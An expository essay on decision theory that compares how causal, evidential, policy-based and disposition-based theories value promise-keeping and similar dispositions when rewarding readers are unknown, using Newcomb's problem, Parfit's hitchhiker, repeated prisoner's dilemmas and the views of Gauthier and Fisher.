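# Valuing a policy in decision theory when the time and place of its rewards are unknown

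## Acts, policies and the problems that separate them

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. Most work in the field analyzes single choices. An agent has some options, each option could turn out in several ways, and the theorist looks for a rule that picks the right one. Some rewards don't fit this approach well. Suppose a shopkeeper extends credit to a customer who seems like the sort of person who pays. She gets the credit because of how she is disposed to act, before she has done anything, and paying the bill later only costs her money. She may also not know which shopkeepers are judging her, when they do it, or whether they made up their minds years ago. To count such rewards without forecasting each one, an agent has to assign a value to a whole way of acting, and the usual tools of decision theory are less suited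 to this than one might expect.

### Expected utility

In decision theory, a probability is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how confident an agent is that something is true, and a utility is a number that measures how much the agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the outcome's probability if the agent takes that option.

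The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Passing is worth 5 to her if she hasn't studied and 1 if she has. Failing is worth −2 if she hasn't studied and −8 if she has. She is 90 percent confident that she will pass if she studies and 20 percent confident if she does not. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has an expected utility of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study, though the margin is small.

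In decision theory, one option dominates another when it gives a better outcome in every possible state of the world. Dominance is a safe guide only when the states do not depend on the act. Not studying dominates studying here, because she does better without the work whether she is going to pass (5 against 1) or fail (−2 against −8). This does not justify skipping the work, because passing depends on whether she studies. Many of the problems below come from the question of what "depend" should mean.

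### Acts, policies and dispositions

An act is what an agent does on one occasion. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every situation the agent might find itself in. Suppose that the weather forecast can give one of two signals, rain or dry, and that there are two acts, taking an umbrella and leaving it at home. There are two ways to respond to the first signal and, for each of them, two ways to respond to the second, so there are four policies:

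| Policy | Forecast: rain | Forecast: dry |
|---|---|---|
| Always take it | take | take |
| Follow the forecast | take | leave |
| Defy the forecast | leave | take |
| Never take it | leave | leave |

The number of policies is the number of acts raised to the power of the number of signals, so it grows fast as signals are added. With a third possible forecast there are eight policies. *Sequential Decisions*, a chapter of a textbook on artificial intelligence, gives an example with only two yes-or-no decisions, whether to check for smoke and whether to call for help. The agent has 1,024 policies because the second decision can depend on everything observed up to then.

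A policy has an expected utility too. It is the average utility of all the complete courses of events that could unfold if the agent followed the policy, weighted by their probabilities.

In the umbrella case, an agent doesn't need to think about policies. The value of a policy there is the sum of two parts, one for each forecast, and each part depends only on what the policy assigns to that forecast. An agent who waits for the forecast and then picks the best act therefore ends up following the best policy anyway. This stops being true when what the agent *would* do in one situation affects what it gets in another, or which situation it ends up in. That usually happens because other people form expectations about what the agent would do and act on them before the agent acts.

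Others form expectations about an agent's disposition, a lasting tendency to act in a certain way in situations of a certain kind. A disposition is the part of a policy that others may detect and reward, though it can also have effects when no one detects it. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) gives the example of Kate, a writer who cares so much about the quality of her books that she works herself into exhaustion and depression. Each bout of overwork makes her less happy than she could have been. But she would stop overworking only if she cared much less about the books, and then the work would bore her, which would be worse. So the disposition is good for her even though some of the acts it leads to are bad for her.

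### Causal and evidential decision theory

The student's calculations used the probability of passing "if she studies". That phrase can be read in two ways, and each reading gives a theory of rational choice.

On the first reading, it means the probability of passing given the information that she studies. Evidential decision theory is the view that an agent should maximise expected utility with the probabilities read in this way:

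V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A and S)

Here A is an act, the sum is over the possible states S, u is utility, and P(S | A) is the probability of S given A, which equals P(S and A) divided by P(A). V(A) measures how good it would be to learn that one will do A.

On the second reading, the phrase is about what studying would bring about. Causal decision theory is the view that this is the reading that matters:

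U(A) = Σ P(A > S) × u(A and S)

The expression A > S means "if the agent were to do A, S would obtain". If the agent has no influence over S, P(A > S) equals P(S) for every act A. The formula goes back to a letter Robert Stalnaker wrote to David Lewis in 1972, published as Stalnaker (1980). Other versions of the causal theory avoid such conditionals and average over the facts the agent cannot influence, but they give the same verdicts in the cases below.

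The two formulas agree for the student because studying is both evidence that she will pass and a cause of her passing. They can differ when something is evidence of an outcome without being a cause of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin of unknown bias. If the coin lands heads, that is some evidence that the next toss will also land heads, but the first toss does not affect the second.

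### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the case in which the two theories recommend different choices, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. Beforehand, a predictor who forecasts such choices correctly 99 percent of the time put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if she predicted that the agent would take both. She has since gone away. The agent knows all of this, and for simplicity a dollar counts as one unit of utility.

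| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

By the evidential formula, taking one box makes it 99 percent likely that the box is full, and taking both makes it 99 percent likely that it is empty:

V(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

V(both boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

These figures come from Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), and with them, taking one box has a much higher expected payoff than taking both. With these amounts of money, taking one box has the higher expected payoff whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05 percent.

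The causal formula gives the opposite answer. The agent's choice cannot change what is in the opaque box, so the probability that the box is full is a fixed number p. Taking only the opaque box is then worth $1,000,000 × p, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. Taking both is better by $1,000 whatever the value of p, because it is better by that amount in each column of the table. This is the same dominance argument that misled the student. It misled her because her act influenced the states, and a causal decision theorist can point out that the act has no such influence here.

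*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the causal case for taking both boxes with an example. Suppose the agent has a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and will signal which choice is better. The friend will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full, so the agent already knows what the advice will be and might as well follow it.

People who favour taking one box tend to point to the results. Those who take one box nearly always leave with $1 million, and those who take both nearly always leave with $1,000. Causal decision theorists reply that business-class passengers are richer on average than economy passengers, but buying a business-class ticket doesn't make anyone rich. On this view, the one-boxers were lucky that their box held the million, and each still passed up $1,000.

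As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article explains, a causal decision theorist can accept that it is rational for an agent who knows a Newcomb problem is coming to cultivate a disposition to take one box, since the predictor will respond to that disposition by filling the box. The theorist can still hold that taking one box is irrational when the moment comes. Causal theorists and one-boxers may therefore agree about which disposition earns more and disagree only about the act.

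Another person can play the predictor's part, so the problem doesn't require science fiction. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes two agents who reason in exactly the same way and must each choose, in separate rooms, whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Each agent's payoffs are those in the table above, with the other agent's choice in place of the prediction.

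### Parfit's hitchhiker

In Newcomb's problem the evidential theory favours the act that goes with the profitable disposition, but in Parfit's hitchhiker neither theory does. In the original version, a man's car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He stops the only other driver and promises her a great reward if she takes him home, where he has the money. He cannot lie convincingly, since a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He is also what Parfit calls "never self-denying": he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Paying will be worse for him once he is home, so he knows that he will not pay. The driver can tell that he is lying, and he spends the night in the desert.

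Parfit argues that nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. As long as the man knows that he is never self-denying, he cannot decide to keep his promise, however much the decision would help him. A different disposition would have helped him, that of someone who keeps promises even when doing so is worse for him.

Later versions of the problem have higher stakes. In the one that Alignment Forum's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* quotes, the traveller is about to die of thirst, and the driver is a selfish expert at reading faces. Yudkowsky and Soares set the loss from being left to die at the equivalent of $1,000,000, the payment on arrival at $1,000, and the driver's accuracy in detecting lies at 99 percent. If her error rate is the same for travellers who would pay and those who would refuse, a traveller who would pay has an expected loss of 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,990 dollars,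 and one who would refuse has an expected loss of 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 dollars.

Once the traveller is safely in the city, at the cash machine, she keeps the money whether she follows causal or evidential decision theory. If she follows causal decision theory, she considers what paying would cause, which is only that she would be $1,000 poorer. If she follows evidential decision theory, she considers what paying would indicate, but she already knows that the driver rescued her, so it would indicate only that she has lost $1,000. Because the driver foresees this, most travellers who reason in either way never reach the city.

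The compliance problem is to explain why an agent should follow the best policy when some other act would now bring a greater reward. Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the reason cannot be gratitude or the wrongness of breaking a promise. The two boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing both full, will leave the $1,000 in the first. An agent who sees both boxes full owes nobody anything, but is otherwise in the position of the traveller at the cash machine.

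One way to deal with the problem is binding, which many authors call precommitment. It means fixing one's later act so that no later choice can change it. The traveller might sign a contract in the desert that transfers the $1,000 automatically on arrival. Agents of both kinds would gladly sign it, because at that point the signature gets them the ride. For a causal decision theorist, the value of binding depends on when it happens. Suppose she is offered a device that will force her to take one box in Newcomb's problem. If it takes effect before the predictor makes the forecast, then by her own causal reckoning it raises her expected payoff from $11,000 to $990,000, so she should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for it. If she is offered the device after the forecast, she will refuse it even as a gift, since it can then only cost her $1,000.

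For an agent who has not bound itself, the question remains, and it has two different answers. Parfit describes how a defender of rational self-interest can hold that it is rational to make oneself trustworthy, but that the trustworthy person still acts irrationally when he pays. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to act predictably as though bound, without any contract or device. Some theories reach a similar result by evaluating whole policies from the standpoint before any observation. Such views are attractive partly because binding takes foresight and planning, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, and can use up resources. The traveller can write a price into a contract with the driver in front of her, but the shopkeeper's customer may not know that anyone is judging her.

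## What has to be known in advance for a disposition to be valued

The shopkeeper's customer knows neither who is judging her nor when. Not knowing when isn't the main difficulty, because ordinary decision theory works quite well for rewards at unknown times, as long as they are later effects of the act. The standard demonstration is the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

### Rewards that the act brings about

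The two identical agents who had to cooperate or defect in separate rooms were playing a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S, with T > R > P > S. Game theorists often set T, R, P and S at 5, 3, 1 and 0. In a single round, defecting dominates. In a repeated game, each player sees what the other did in earlier rounds and can respond to it.

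Suppose the other player follows grim trigger, the rule of cooperating until the opponent defects and defecting ever after. After every round there is a chance δ that the game goes on. A player who always cooperates can expect R + δR + δ²R + …, which comes to R/(1 − δ). A player who defects at once gets T in that round and P in all later ones, which comes to T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good whenever

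δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With the usual payoffs the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or one half.

To make this calculation, the player needs to know the payoffs, how the opponent will respond, and how likely another round is, but doesn't need to know any dates. Because the chance of another round never changes, the comparison comes out the same in every round, and the player gains nothing by guessing which round will be the last.

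Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, tested whether people reason this way. They had 100 students play 24 such games against a computer program that the students knew was following grim trigger, with payoffs that again put the threshold at one half. Cooperation in the first round rose from 9.5 percent when the chance of another round was 0.1 to 76 percent when it was 0.7. Overall, the students cooperated in 48 percent of first rounds, whereas the best strategy was to cooperate in 33 percent. Many who cooperated at first defected later in the same game. Duffy and colleagues suspect that these students were trying to guess the final round.

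Knowing the date can even leave players worse off. If both players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma know exactly how many rounds it will last, they will defect in the last one, because nobody can punish them afterwards. Cooperating in the round before then gains them nothing, so they defect there too, and so on back to the first round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* sets out this argument, called backward induction, and notes how much each player must know about the other's knowledge for it to work. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that slight uncertainty about the length can make cooperation possible, even if the players always know the number of rounds to within one and nearly always know it exactly. Salmi (2024), in *Private Information about the Game Horizon*, gets a similar result for players who each privately know a deadline, even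 when the two deadlines are closely correlated.

Cooperation can also survive a known final round if the players choose one policy for the whole game instead of choosing each act separately. In a model from *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026), each player picks one probability of following grim trigger and must use it in every round. With three rounds and the usual payoffs, a player who sets this probability slightly below 1 adds the same small chance of defecting to each round. Each defection gains the player 2, for a total of 6 over the three rounds. But a first defection also loses the player 2 in every remaining round, which is 4 after the first round, 2 after the second and nothing after the third. These losses also total 6, so they balance the gains. With more rounds, the losses exceed the gains. The player would still prefer to defect only in the last round,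 but the model doesn't allow a different probability for that round.

### The promise example

In all these games, the opponent sees the act and reacts to it, so a causal decision theorist can cooperate without thinking about policies. In the promise example, which is an invented illustration, the act causes no such reaction.

An agent expects three occasions on which it will lose 10 by keeping a promise and nobody will find out whether it kept it. All three come after the agent has first reflected on how to decide. There may also be benefactors who give 100 to anyone disposed to keep such promises. The agent cannot identify them, but it expects 0.5 of them on average. Each benefactor bases the gift on a reading, an event in which someone detects or predicts the agent's disposition and sets a reward accordingly. The readings are accurate, and half of the expected readings come before the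 agent first reflects, half after. A benefactor who reads the agent before then has to predict its disposition, because the agent has not formed it yet. No single act of keeping or breaking a promise affects any reading.

Whether keeping the promises is worthwhile depends on what the agent is valuing. The figures below are all relative to breaking the promises.

| What the agent values | What it counts | Value |
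|---|---|---|
| Keeping a promise on one occasion | the effects of that act | −10 |
| Adopting the disposition on reflection | the effects of adopting it | 0.25 × 100 − 3 × 10 = −5 |
| The policy of keeping such promises | every reward that goes with the policy | 0.5 × 100 − 3 × 10 = +20 |

A causal decision theorist who waits for each occasion will find −10 every time and break all three promises.

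The figure of −5 is for an agent that looks further ahead but still counts only effects. Such an agent can have reason to bind itself before a reading, which Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, calls uncontroversial in the case of Newcomb's problem. The problem is with readings taken before it binds itself. Arbital's *Son of CDT*, an entry in an online reference work, describes a causal decision theorist that can write the code of its own successor. The successor will take one box if the predictor examined the successor itself, but both boxes if the predictor examined the original agent and worked out from it what the successor would be like. The original agent saw no reason to write it otherwise, since nothing it wrote could change a forecast that already existed. In the promise example, the same reasoning leaves out half of the expected gifts, and the remaining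 25 doesn't cover the cost of 30.

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, gives a principled defence of this cut-off. He proposes to judge decision theories by imagined experiments, in which the experimenter varies the theory an agent uses, holds fixed whatever the theory has no causal influence on, and compares the average payoffs. Such an experiment starts when the agent can adopt a theory. If the predictor made the forecast before the agent was born, Greene argues, an experiment that counted the forecast would measure the efficacy of whatever produced the agent, not the agent's own rationality. On his view, then, +20 would partly measure that efficacy.

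The case for +20 is that agents who follow the policy end up 20 better off on average than agents who don't, whenever the readings occur. The two standards would not conflict if more than 60 percent of the expected readings came after reflection, because adopting the disposition would then be worthwhile too.

### Why expected numbers are enough

The agent reached +20 without a forecast of any particular gift. It could do so because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, a fact called the linearity of expectation. This holds whether or not the parts of the sum are independent of one another. If N is the number of benefactors and K the number of occasions, the value of the policy is

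E[100N − 10K] = 100 × E[N] − 10 × E[K] = 50 − 30 = 20

The agent might think that there is one benefactor with probability one half and otherwise none, or that there are ten with probability one twentieth and otherwise none. Both beliefs give an average of 0.5 benefactors and a value of 20, so the agent doesn't need to decide between them. It also doesn't need to assign dates or names to the benefactors.

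This assumes that each gift adds the same amount however many others arrive. The promise example follows a common way of modelling a series of choices, described by Schwarz, in which each stage yields some utility and the total is the sum over the stages. If a second gift were worth nothing to an agent that already had one, the averages would no longer be enough to value the policy. The policy would still be worth 20 to an agent that believed in a single possible benefactor, but it would be worth 100/20 − 30 = −25 to one that believed in ten.

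With discounting, the timing of rewards matters again. Suppose the agent values a reward 10 percent less for each year it has to wait, and that all the costs fall now. If the gifts come in four years, their expected value is 50 × 0.9⁴, or about 32.8, and the policy is still worthwhile. If they come in five years, their expected value is about 29.5, and it no longer is. The agent still doesn't need a schedule, because linearity also applies to discounted amounts, but it now needs the expected number of gifts for each year rather than only the expected total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a discount factor and a chance of continuation play the same mathematical role in a repeated game, so δ in the earlier formula can stand for either.

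A discounting agent must also settle the date from which it discounts. With a constant rate, moving that date multiplies every amount by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ranking of policies. With other patterns of discounting, the ranking can change as time passes, and the agent may later reject a policy it once preferred. An agent that gives no weight to the past is a separate case, because it would leave every gift it has already received out of its valuation.

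The expected number of benefactors must also be net of the agents who would penalize the disposition. Schwarz illustrates this with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look the same as in Newcomb's problem, but the demon who fills them has tried to detect what the agent would do in the original problem, and puts the million in the opaque box only for those who would take both boxes there. Everyone should take both boxes in this case. Someone disposed to take one box in the original problem then leaves with $1,000, and someone disposed to take both leaves with $1,001,000. Schwarz thinks that the case is no more far-fetched than the original, and that nobody can say which disposition does better without more information about the world.

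In the promise example, the policy's value would fall from 20 to zero if the expected number of hostile readers were 0.2 and each took 100 from anyone disposed to keep such promises. So the argument depends on how common the two sorts of reader are, which is an empirical question. Soares (2014) argues in *Newcomblike problems are the norm* that problems in which others read the agent are not strange edge cases. A commenter on Schwarz's post cites Soares and adds that people constantly offer trust on the basis of someone's character, whereas vengeful demons are rare, which seems right about everyday life. Schwarz replies that real people also care about integrity, reputation and each other, so these situations may not be Newcomb problems once people's utilities include all of this. His reply doesn't challenge the commenter's estimate of the frequencies, but it suggests that many people who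 keep promises have reasons that the promise example leaves out.

### When the act is evidence of a reading

An evidential decision theorist can assign a positive value to a single act of keeping the promise. Suppose the agent has reached the last of the three occasions, doesn't know what the benefactors have decided, and isn't sure what its own disposition is. Keeping the promise would be evidence that it has the rewarded disposition, and so that gifts have come or will come. If keeping the promise rather than breaking it raises the probability the agent assigns to having that disposition by x, then the evidential expected value of keeping it is higher by 50x − 10, which is positive when x is above 0.2.

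Now suppose the agent gets a complete list of the gifts it has received and will receive. It is then in the same position as the evidential traveller at the cash machine, and it breaks the promise, although the readings and the policy's average payoff haven't changed.

Greene notes that evidential theorists reverse themselves in the same way when both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent. Many people who agree with them about the opaque case do not. Schwarz found that few of the one-boxers among the undergraduates he taught were evidential theorists. After some discussion, many of these one-boxers agreed that their reasoning supported taking one box even when both boxes were transparent. They argued that a commitment to taking one box makes the million likely, and that seeing the money doesn't refute this.

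The evidential theory can count rewards from unknown readers only if the agent doesn't know how the readings turned out and is unsure of its own disposition. The second condition is needed because an agent already certain that it keeps its promises learns nothing about itself by keeping another.

### Four levels of advance knowledge

The agent in the promise example knows the expected numbers but not the timing. Other agents may know more or less, and which methods they can use depends on what they know.

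An agent with a schedule of rewards knows who will read its disposition, when, and what reward each reader will give. It can then bind itself before each future reading, as the traveller in the desert could by signing a contract with the driver, so only past readings are a problem.

An agent with probabilities over situations knows which kinds of situation it may face and how likely each one is. It has nobody to sign a contract with, but it can calculate the expected value of every policy. The promise example is at this level, which requires more knowledge than it may seem to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an argument about a shopkeeper and a customer who can calculate that they will never do business more than 10¹² times. Backward induction seems to need only an upper limit like this, in which case the two should cheat each other from the start. The reply is that if they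 knew the chance of a further transaction at every stage, as the standard model assumes, they would also know the exact stage at which that chance falls to zero. Real shopkeepers know only a loose upper limit, which is much weaker knowledge.

Other agents assign a situation no probability beforehand but can recognise and understand it when it comes. Greene notes that the classic Newcomb problem is usually of this sort, since the agent hears of the prediction only when it gets the offer. He uses this against the philosopher Edward McClennen, who held that a rational agent resolves on the best plan and later carries it out. An agent without forewarning never made a resolution, so on McClennen's theory it should take both boxes. The natural repair is to ask what the agent *would* have resolved, but then the agent has to work out in retrospect how likely its earlier self should have thought the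 situation.

Schwarz doubts that anyone is ever in this position, because he thinks an agent can always assign probabilities, even if they are vague or indeterminate. He may be right, but vague probabilities don't always help an agent decide. An agent that can only put the expected number of benefactors between 0.1 and 0.9 can only put the policy's value between −20 and +60, so it still doesn't know what to do.

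Finally, an agent may have no conception of a situation. For example, it may never have occurred to the agent that someone might reward dispositions. Such benefactors are then missing from its list of possibilities, not just improbable. The agent could set aside some probability for "something I haven't thought of", but it would have no idea which acts would do better in that case. If it later conceives of benefactors, it undergoes awareness growth, which the theory of open-minded updatelessness tries to accommodate. A broadly described disposition may still earn rewards that the agent never conceived of. Someone who keeps her promises will satisfy a benefactor who rewards promise-keeping, even if she never imagined one, but she couldn't have counted the gift when she decided what sort of person to be.

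### Questions for comparing proposals

One can classify any proposal by which of these levels of knowledge it requires and, if it requires probabilities, by which ones. The promise example needs probabilities for the benefactors, for any hostile readers and, on some ways of counting, for the number of readings already over.

The value of a policy depends on the vantage point from which the agent evaluates it. An agent that evaluates it at the moment of reflection and counts only effects gets −5, while one that evaluates it from a standpoint before every reading gets +20. Greene finds that existing theories use different vantage points. David Gauthier's uses an unspecified earlier time, McClennen's uses the time of the agent's actual resolution, and Christopher Meacham's uses the agent's probabilities before any evidence. An earlier vantage point brings more rewards into the sum, some of which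 may come from a branch of events that did not happen.

Valuing a disposition also requires specifying which facts the agent takes to depend on the option it is considering. An early benefactor's forecast and the agent's later conduct may both result from the agent's upbringing, in which case the conduct is evidence of the forecast but doesn't cause it. Or the benefactor may have reached the forecast through the same reasoning that the agent will use, and some theorists hold that the forecast then depends logically on the agent's decision. Two proposals can use the same probabilities and vantage point but differ on whether to count this benefactor's 100.

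Even if the agent accepts that the policy is worth +20, it is unclear why it should comply, because on each occasion complying loses it 10 and has no further effects. In the LessWrong discussion *desirable dispositions and rational actions*, one participant argues that only dispositions matter, because an agent whose code contained an instruction to take both boxes would have had that instruction when the predictor read it. According to another comment, a disposition to ignore threats was good to have, but would have been better with an exception for threats that plainly come from accidental mental glitches, which the disposition does nothing to discourage. An agent in the promise example might likewise want to keep its promises except when no benefactor is reading it. If benefactors can detect the exception and therefore withhold the gift, the agent loses more from the exception than it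 gains. If they can't, the policy with the exception is better. The hard case is an agent that has no such exception, has already received its gifts, knows that no more will come, and still has a promise to keep.

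## Choosing a disposition: Gauthier and Fisher

The philosopher David Gauthier held that the agent should keep its promise even after it has received its gifts and knows that no more will come. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he applied the test of expected utility to dispositions and then judged acts by the dispositions they come from. By his definition, which Greene quotes from the book, a disposition is rational if and only if someone who holds it can expect her choices to yield at least as much utility as the choices she would make with any other disposition. An act is rational if it results from such a disposition, even when another act would have yielded more utility.

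### Constrained maximization

Gauthier wanted to show that self-interested people have reason to honour agreements they could profitably break. He compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximizer always chooses the act with the highest expected utility. A constrained maximizer cooperates with people she expects to cooperate in return, provided she expects to do better this way than if nobody cooperated. She behaves like a straightforward maximizer towards everyone else, so she is harder to exploit than someone who cooperates with everybody.

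Gauthier argues that, under certain conditions, it is rational to be disposed to follow a fair cooperative scheme instead of maximizing one's own utility (McClennen 2009, *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*). One condition is that people can, to some extent, recognize each other's dispositions. If everyone's disposition were visible, constrained maximizers would cooperate among themselves and straightforward maximizers would find nobody to exploit. If nobody could tell the two apart, straightforward maximizers would do better. Gauthier thought that real people are "translucent", meaning that others can often see their dispositions but sometimes get them wrong.

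To find out how translucent people must be, give being exploited a utility of 0 and successful defection a utility of 1. Non-cooperation is worth u′ to each party and cooperation is worth u″, with u′ below u″ and both between 0 and 1. Three probabilities matter:

- p is the probability that two constrained maximizers who meet will recognise each other and cooperate.
- q is the probability that, when a constrained maximizer meets a straightforward one, she takes him for one of her own kind while he sees what she is, so that he exploits her.
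- r is the probability that a randomly chosen member of the population is a constrained maximizer.

In all other meetings nobody cooperates and each person gets u′. A constrained maximizer therefore starts from u′, gains u″ − u′ whenever she meets and recognises her own kind, and loses u′ whenever someone exploits her:

u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′

A straightforward maximizer gains only when he meets a constrained maximizer and exploits her:

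u′ + rq(1 − u′)

The first expression is larger than the second when

p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/(r(u″ − u′))

The first term on the right compares what a defector gains with what a cooperator gains. The second term accounts for the risk of exploitation and grows as constrained maximizers become rarer.

Suppose that u′ is 1/3, u″ is 2/3 and half the population are constrained maximizers. The first term is then 2 and the second is 1, so p must be more than three times q. If p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, a constrained maximizer can expect about 0.43 per meeting and a straightforward maximizer 0.40. If p is 0.6 and q is 0.3, the constrained maximizer can expect about 0.38 and the straightforward maximizer 0.43.

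Only the ratio of p to q matters here. Constrained maximizers who recognise each other in 4 percent of their meetings still do better than straightforward maximizers if the latter exploit them in 1 percent, because a constrained maximizer who recognises nobody gets u′. The promise example requires more reliable recognition, because an agent who keeps the promises loses 30 whether or not anyone recognises it. Suppose that each benefactor rewards a promise-keeper with probability p and mistakes a promise-breaker for a promise-keeper with probability q. The policy of keeping the promises is then worth 50p − 30 and the policy of breaking them is worth 50q, so keeping them is better only if p exceeds q by more than 0.6.

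Gauthier's condition does not refer to particular times or people. An agent can apply it knowing only the payoffs and three frequencies, so it suits agents that have probabilities over situations but no schedule of rewards.

The frequency of constrained maximizers, r, is harder to determine than it seems. With the same payoffs, the ratio of p to q must exceed 11 if only a tenth of the population are constrained maximizers, and about 2.1 if nine tenths are. With a ratio of 4, constraint has the higher expected utility if more than a third of the population practise it. If everyone chooses a disposition at the same time, though, r depends on what they all decide, and people in a population that starts below one third have no reason to switch to constraint. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, makes an objection of this kind. He first improves the argument by allowing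 for accidental exploitation, which can happen when one constrained maximizer recognises another without being recognised in turn. He then contends that even the improved argument fails as an account of strategic choice, and that it arguably applies only to a single actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. The argument is still of some use to an agent facing unknown benefactors, provided that the benefactors' habits are already settled.

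### Dispositions that outlive their usefulness

The condition doesn't specify when anyone acquires a disposition or acts on it. Parfit (2001) argues in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* that Gauthier cannot leave out these times, because a disposition can be good for someone at one time and bad for her at another.

Gauthier first held that it is rational for someone to act on a disposition if she acquired it because she reasonably believed it would make her life go better. Parfit tests this with two men on a desert island, each of whom can tell exactly how the other is disposed to act. One has a bomb, always carries out his threats, and intends to make the other his slave. The other protects himself by becoming disposed to ignore threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the man with the bomb threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. On Gauthier's early view, it is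 rational for the other man to refuse, although he knows that he will die.

Gauthier once accepted this conclusion. He later required that the agent still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made his life go better, so that nobody has to stick to a disposition that has plainly failed. Parfit then changes the story so that the man would have died some time ago if he had not learned to ignore threats. The disposition has now done him more good than harm, so on the revised view he should still let himself be blown up. Parfit adds that a rescue party has just landed on the beach, to rule out the thought that death is better than slavery.

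Parfit suggests that Gauthier could retreat further and hold that it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it makes one's life go better. The man on the island can then rationally hand over the coconut. But Gauthier would lose his argument about promises, because trustworthiness is useful mainly while people are negotiating agreements. Someone who could break an old promise quickly and in secret would do best to stop being trustworthy just long enough to break it.

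These versions give different advice in the promise example. Suppose an agent adopts the disposition before any of the readings. On Gauthier's original view, it should keep all three promises whatever it learns afterwards. On his revised view, it may stop if it learns that no benefactor has rewarded it or ever will. On the view that Parfit offers him, it may stop once the last reading is over, even if it has received 100. A benefactor who can detect this reasoning, and who expects the promises to fall due after the readings, would not regard the agent as a promise-keeper and so would not reward it.

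A defender of Gauthier might reply that a truly trustworthy person is *unable* to break her promise, so nobody can call her irrational for keeping it. Parfit does not accept this. If the man on the island cannot bring himself to give up the coconut, the strength of his disposition may excuse him from some kinds of criticism but doesn't make his refusal rational.

### Fisher's critical point

In *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*, Justin Fisher criticises Gauthier's formulation and develops one that he considers more defensible. He ties each choice to a single moment, its critical point, which is the most recent time before the choice that would have been a natural opportunity for the normal shaping of dispositions. On his view, the rational choice is the one that results from the disposition it would have been best to acquire at that point.

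In short scenarios such as Newcomb's problem, Fisher places the critical point before the first event in the usual description, and therefore before the prediction. Causal decision theorists agree that acquiring a disposition to take one box is beneficial at that point, and on Fisher's theory the act itself is then rational too. Fisher also applies the theory to an imagined case in which a gene causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes, while smoking itself does no harm. Not smoking would be evidence that one lacks the gene, so evidential decision theory seems to recommend giving up a harmless pleasure. But changing a person's habits could not alter the gene, so on Fisher's theory someone who enjoys cigarettes should smoke.

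The theory gives no single answer in the promise example, because the answer depends on where the critical point falls:

| Critical point | Expected gifts that the disposition can still bring about | Promises still to come | Value of the disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before every reading | 0.5 | 3 | 50 − 30 = +20 |
| At the agent's first reflection | 0.25 | 3 | 25 − 30 = −5 |
| After the last reading, just before the last promise | 0 | 1 | −10 |

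If upbringing is the natural time for shaping character, and all the benefactors do their reading later, the agent gets +20 and should keep its promises. If the natural time is the agent's first reflection on how to decide, it gets −5 and should break them. Agents that regularly review their own character raise a further difficulty, because Fisher defines the critical point as the *most recent* opportunity before a choice. Every review therefore moves the point closer to the promise and leaves fewer readings after it. Fisher can answer that people don't normally remake their characters between one promise and the next. That seems true of people, but it makes whether an agent should keep its promises depend on how easily it changes, which has no obvious bearing on the rewards its disposition brings.

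Fisher doesn't think intuitions about cases give a strong reason to prefer either his theory or causal decision theory. He argues instead from what people use the notion of rationality for, which he takes to be an empirical question, and he claims that his theory serves those uses better. Teaching might be one such use. When a parent calls a child's choice foolish, the choice has already been made, and the remark is useful mainly for its effect on how the child will choose in future. A notion of rationality that applies to dispositions suits this use well. But people also ask what it is rational to do while they are making a decision, when their characters are already formed. In that situation, the causal theorist's point that the boxes are already full or empty seems more relevant.

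### The exchange of 2009

In 2009, Yudkowsky outlined his own decision theory in the post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. An agent that follows this theory chooses as though it controlled the output of the computation it is running, wherever that computation takes place, including inside a predictor's simulation. One commenter on the post pointed out that Fisher had already proposed something similar.

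Gary Drescher objected that the critical point can come too late. Suppose the predictor based the forecast on a snapshot of the universe taken before the agent was born, or before humans evolved. Nothing that shapes the agent's disposition can influence that forecast, but agents who take one box can still expect to do better. The early readings in the promise example pose the same problem.

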